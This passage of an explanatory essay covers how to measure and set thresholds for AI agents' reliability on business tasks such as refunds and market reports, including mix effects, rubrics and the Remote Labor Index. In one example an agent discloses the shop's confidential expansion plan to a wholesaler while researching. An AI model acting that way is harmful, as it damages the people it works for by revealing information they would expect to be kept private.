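The shop could use a milder version of this rule by listing, before it orders the report, the ten or so claims its decision depends on, such as the size of the market and the cost of permits. The report would fail if any of these were wrong, while the other claims would have a separate, looser limit. For 98% of reports to get all ten right, each claim would need to be right about 99.8% of the time. That allows about one error in 500, which is demanding but far less so than one in 9,900.

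For partial work, the most useful score is probably the percentage of time it saves. If an analyst would need 20 hours to write a report but only five to check and repair the agent's version, the score is 75%. If checking and repair take 25 hours, the score is −25%. The share of correct claims can't reveal this loss because it never falls below zero.

### A steady percentage can hide a decline

Even with an agreed unit, a percentage depends on which tasks arrive. Suppose the refund agent handles easy requests, such as unopened returns, and hard ones, such as damage claims. The figures in this example are invented.

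| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 8,000, with 99.5% correct | 9,200, with 99.0% correct |
| Hard requests | 2,000, with 92.0% correct | 800, with 86.5% correct |
| Failures | 40 + 160 = 200 | 92 + 108 = 200 |
| Overall share correct | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The agent has got worse at both kinds of request, and its overall score hasn't moved because more of the requests are easy.

The score can also fall when the agent improves. If the shop adds a button that lets customers settle most unopened returns themselves, the agent might be left with 4,000 easy requests, of which it gets 99.6% right, and 2,000 hard ones, of which it gets 93% right. It has improved at both kinds of request and makes 156 errors instead of 200, but its score falls to 97.4% and it misses the objective.

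Something similar has happened to human translators. On the Ukrainian platform Freelancehunt, the median price of a translation job doubled between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while the number of jobs fell by 63.5%, according to Finance.ua's *Фриланс у 2026 році* (2026). This is probably because customers now do the smallest jobs with AI, which leaves translators the larger and harder ones. So a translator who made more errors per job in 2026 might have been working as well as before.

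The usual remedy is to apply each month's success rates to a fixed mix. With January's mix, the agent's June score would be

0.8 × 99.0% + 0.2 × 86.5% = 96.5%

which makes the decline obvious. The shop needs a separate sample for each kind of request, though. A random sample of 400 June requests would contain only about 32 hard ones, giving a margin of about 12 points on their success rate. Reviewing 200 of each kind would reduce that to about 5 points.

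It also has to sort the requests by something it knows before the agent starts, such as whether the policy requires a photograph. Otherwise, someone could call a request hard because the agent failed it. The time a person needs may not be a good way to sort work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents were no less successful on the freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

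### Rules that nobody stated

While researching the Polish report, the agent emails a Warsaw wholesaler for prices and mentions that the shop plans to open there next spring. Nobody had told the agent to keep the plan secret. It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake or its instructions were incomplete.

Huang and colleagues count breaches of undisclosed rules as failures in AM-Bench, which is sensible for comparing versions of the same task. This scoring doesn't settle who is to blame for a breach, and they advise users to state their goals and constraints explicitly.

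A fair test is what a competent person would have done with the same instructions and documents. Almost any consultant would have kept the plan confidential, or at least asked, so the email is the agent's failure. If the report recommends a manufacturer that the shop's owner refuses to deal with because of an old quarrel, the fault is in the instruction, since no consultant could have known that. Some cases fall in between. If the shop always quotes prices without tax, as ten earlier reports in a shared folder do, the agent should have noticed, provided the harness gave it access to the folder.

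The shop can test what "a competent person" would do by giving the task to three experienced people who have never heard of the rule. Without such a test, the standard is as vague as the rule in dispute. If the three keep to the rule anyway or ask about it, the agent should have done the same. If they break it too, the shop writes the rule down, and any later breach counts against the agent. This is too expensive to do for every complaint, but reasonable for one that could end a contract.

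The shop's own objective should count both kinds of failure, because the leaked plan and the unwelcome recommendation both harmed the shop. A contract with a supplier should count only failures that the supplier could have avoided. The difference between the two failure rates roughly measures how much the shop could gain from better instructions.

### Targets that make the work worse

Once a number affects someone's bonus or fee, people will change the agent to improve that number. Even an honest engineer may do harm without noticing by rewriting the agent's instructions until the dashboard looks better.

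Suppose the shop promises to settle 95% of requests within an hour, and 500 of its 10,000 requests are ambiguous. If the agent asks all 500 customers what they mean and they reply the next day, these requests alone use up the 5% that may be late. If it guesses instead and is right 60% of the time, it easily meets the speed target but makes 200 wrong refunds, which uses up the month's error budget.

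A cap on escalations has a similar effect. In the earlier example, capping them at 400 a month instead of the cheapest level of 1,200 would cause 83 more errors and cost the shop 10,200 euros a month, even though its escalation figures would improve.

A pass-rate target rewards a team for keeping hard tasks away from the agent. With January's figures, the team could raise the agent's score from 98% to 99.5% by sending all 2,000 hard requests to employees. Leaving out tasks can also unintentionally skew comparisons between suppliers. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK. The leaderboard had left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had done some of the work. Counting those nine as zero would have lowered Fable's score by about 7% of its value. Whether that would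 have been fairer depends on whether a customer would have received the fallback model's work.

Each of these targets has a fairly simple repair:

| Target | Repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stop the clock while the customer has the question | Needless questions become a way to gain time |
| Cap on escalations | Charge the agent's team the 8 euros that each review costs | The team may underestimate what errors cost |
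| Pass rate | Report coverage beside it, and use a fixed mix of tasks | Someone may relabel hard tasks |

Any number that people can influence has some loophole, so the shop needs at least one measure that nobody's pay depends on, such as random reviews by experts outside the team.

### Narrowing the task

The simplest way to get a usable threshold is to give the agent a narrower task whose answers can be checked. A shop deciding whether to enter the Polish market could ask the agent to list the Polish coffee machine sales of twelve named companies, with the annual report page for each figure. Each company has one right answer, so the shop can count errors and set a limit, which it couldn't do if it asked "Should we enter the Polish market?"

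Narrow tasks can be hard too. The AA-AnalystAgent benchmark tests models on real spreadsheets and reports, with tasks such as working out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. That is far from 98%, but a buyer knows what the figure means and can decide whether to check every answer.

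When the task is narrowed, the agent no longer does the part that needed judgement. All twelve sales figures may be right and the decision to enter Poland still be foolish. Someone at the shop has to combine the figures, and the supplier's threshold doesn't cover that step. This arrangement works well if the shop has an analyst who lacked only the time to collect the figures, but poorly if it wanted the agent because it has no analyst.

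### Agreeing a scoring guide in advance

A scoring guide lists what graders will look for and how much each item counts. It prevents either side from inventing a requirement after seeing the work. People also have to think about unstated rules early, so some of them get written down.

There is good reason to doubt that a rubric is enough. *TASTE* used one from the start, yet agreement among its researchers before discussion was only 53%. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each freelance project but abandoned them because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The Center for AI Safety found this in a later project that called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator, which would have satisfied a rubric item for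 a "realistic picture of the bathroom".

A guide works better if it is short and people have tried it out. The shop and the supplier could each grade the same 30 old reports separately, discuss their differences as the researchers did, and rewrite the items that caused them. If they still disagree about six of the 30 reports, they should not sign a contract that depends on a difference of two percentage points. The guide should also allow an overall verdict, so that a useless report can fail even if it meets every item.

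### Comparing with a human professional

The two sides can compare the agent's work with a professional's instead of defining good work. The best-known such measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work they delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

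An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
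| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from the index's 10 November ranking, which has Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Anthropic had announced the leading model the day before in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week after the ranking.

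The number of acceptable projects from the best agent rose from about six to about 99 in 13 months. Not all of this is due to better models. The budget at launch was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The speed of the change matters more to a buyer than its cause, because a supplier that promised 10% acceptable projects in October 2025 would have failed badly at first and met the promise easily a year later. A threshold for this kind of work therefore needs a date on which both sides will revise it.

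The comparison's great advantage is that it doesn't require defining a perfect report. But a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that the agent is 41.3% as reliable as a person. Scale Labs' ranking doesn't include a second freelancer, whose work would also sometimes be worse than the first one's. The freelancers chose which past work to offer, and the researchers kept only 240 of 550 projects after checking them for quality and completeness, so agents are being compared with better-than-average human work. On the other hand, the score may be too high, because graders took an average of about 11 minutes to judge work that had taken a person an average of 29 hours, and they could easily have missed faults that a client would find later.

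The index also leaves out projects that require the freelancer to talk to the client. Agents therefore never have to choose between asking and guessing, so a high score would not show that they could handle a vague brief.

Grading one agent's work by hand takes about 137 person-hours, with three people each spending an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety tried an automatic judge and adjusted it until it passed about as much of the earlier models' work as people had. On newer models the judge passed far too much work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use such a judge to decide which of two agents to test further, but not whether either had met a threshold.

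The standard also depends on which professional the agent is compared with. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An employer will often want more than a reasonable client would accept from a freelancer, since a colleague should know the organisation's habits. The shop should therefore compare the agent's reports with its own consultant's, without telling graders who wrote which. If the agent is as good as the consultant, graders will prefer each about half the time.

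### Promising the process

A supplier can also make promises about its process instead of the quality of the result. For the Polish report, it might promise to link every figure to its source, have a named analyst check the ten critical claims, correct any error within two working days, and keep the agent from contacting anyone outside the shop. The shop can verify all of this from records, without deciding whether the report is good.

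A supplier can keep every one of these promises and still deliver a bad report. The Center for AI Safety's agents had a built-in review process: a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The centre found that this improved the results, but people still rejected 84% of Fable 5's projects. Human reviewers also miss errors, as the studies of planted errors show. A promise of review is much more useful if the supplier also reports what share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

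Reversibility is the strongest of the process promises because its value doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error in advance. If the shop begins with a three-month trial of 50 coffee machines that the manufacturer will take back, it loses little money if the report is wrong. For the same reason, a fast correction time is useful for figures that the shop will use repeatedly, but it doesn't help with the email to the wholesaler, which nobody can unsend.

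The right response for the shop depends largely on how many reports it orders. If it buys hundreds a year, it can set a limit on errors in the narrow factual parts and have graders compare a sample of whole reports with its consultant's. If it buys four a year, a percentage is almost meaningless. One bad report would lower the supplier's success rate to 75%, and it would take 75 years to collect the 300 reports without a failure that support a failure rate below 1%. In that case, the shop should pay for the process promises and check the ten critical claims itself.
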